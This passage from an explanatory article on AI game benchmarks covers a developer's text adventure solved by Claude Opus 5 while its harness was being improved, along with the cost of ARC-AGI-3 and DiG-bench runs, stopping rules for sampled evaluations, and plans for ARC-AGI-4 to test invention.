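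One developer's hand-made text adventure from April 2026 shows the same pattern on a small scale. The player must find three keys across ten rooms to escape. In the hardest puzzle, a crank in one room turns a different room, and the player has to notice the effect there. The developer expected this to stop models for a good while.

Claude Opus 5 escaped in August, in 76 turns, compared with 48 for perfect play. It wasted seven turns on three wrong theories about how to use a magnifying glass, which suggests it was working out the puzzle rather than recalling the solution.

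But the developer had also spent the four months improving the harness, adding a map, a record of causes and effects, and a step that required the model to review its theories. The developer made the last changes the night before the win. Running Opus 5 with the original harness would have helped show how much of the progress came from the model. The developer decided that the benchmark was saturated and saw little point in extending it.

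Builders who want to keep comparing models with people can look for games where people still have an advantage. They could start with the 4% of ARC-AGI-3 levels on which GPT-6 Astra didn't use fewer actions than the median person. Some of these levels will be in that group by chance, because the median often comes from only a few players, but others may have a feature that models still handle badly.

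Builders could also make longer games, as DiG-bench does, or compare models with experts. An expert's win would still prove that a game is beatable, but not that people can beat it without training, which is a large part of why a model's failure is interesting.

### What an evaluation costs

ARC Prize's 12 Astra runs cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each, or $315 to $905 per environment, and roughly $359,000 in total. Having one person play an environment cost about $13 to $21, including any bonus for finishing it.

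At these prices, builders rarely repeat a run, so they can't tell how much a score varies by chance. Small research groups may not be able to afford even one run.

DiG-bench's usual cap of $200 per game limits the cost of a full 70-game run to $14,000. But five of Claude Fable 5's runs on the 20 hardest games reached the cap and so counted as losses. Some of those games may look harder than they are because the cap ended the run before the model could finish.

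Better models can be cheaper to test. ARC Prize found that Astra's runs generally cost less at higher reasoning settings, because the model solved games in fewer actions and so needed fewer calls. A builder can also save money by starting with a small sample from each tier and skipping the full set if the model wins or loses almost everything. The builder has to set the stopping rule beforehand, or a lucky start could decide the score.

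### What ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test

Faisal reports that the foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. Case and Danger similarly describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

Asking agents to invent something could let the benchmark get harder, since inventing is harder than discovering rules that a designer has already written. Invention will also be harder to score, because people may disagree about whether an idea is new or useful, whereas software can check whether an agent has won an ARC-AGI-3 level.

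If the designers find an exact way to score inventions, developers may be able to use it to train models. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough knowledge and get exact feedback on whether their answers are correct. A benchmark with a reliable automatic score provides that feedback, at least for its public tasks.

The human test will also need rethinking. Two out of ten strangers can often work out an unfamiliar game in 20 minutes, but it's much less certain that they could come up with a new idea in that time.
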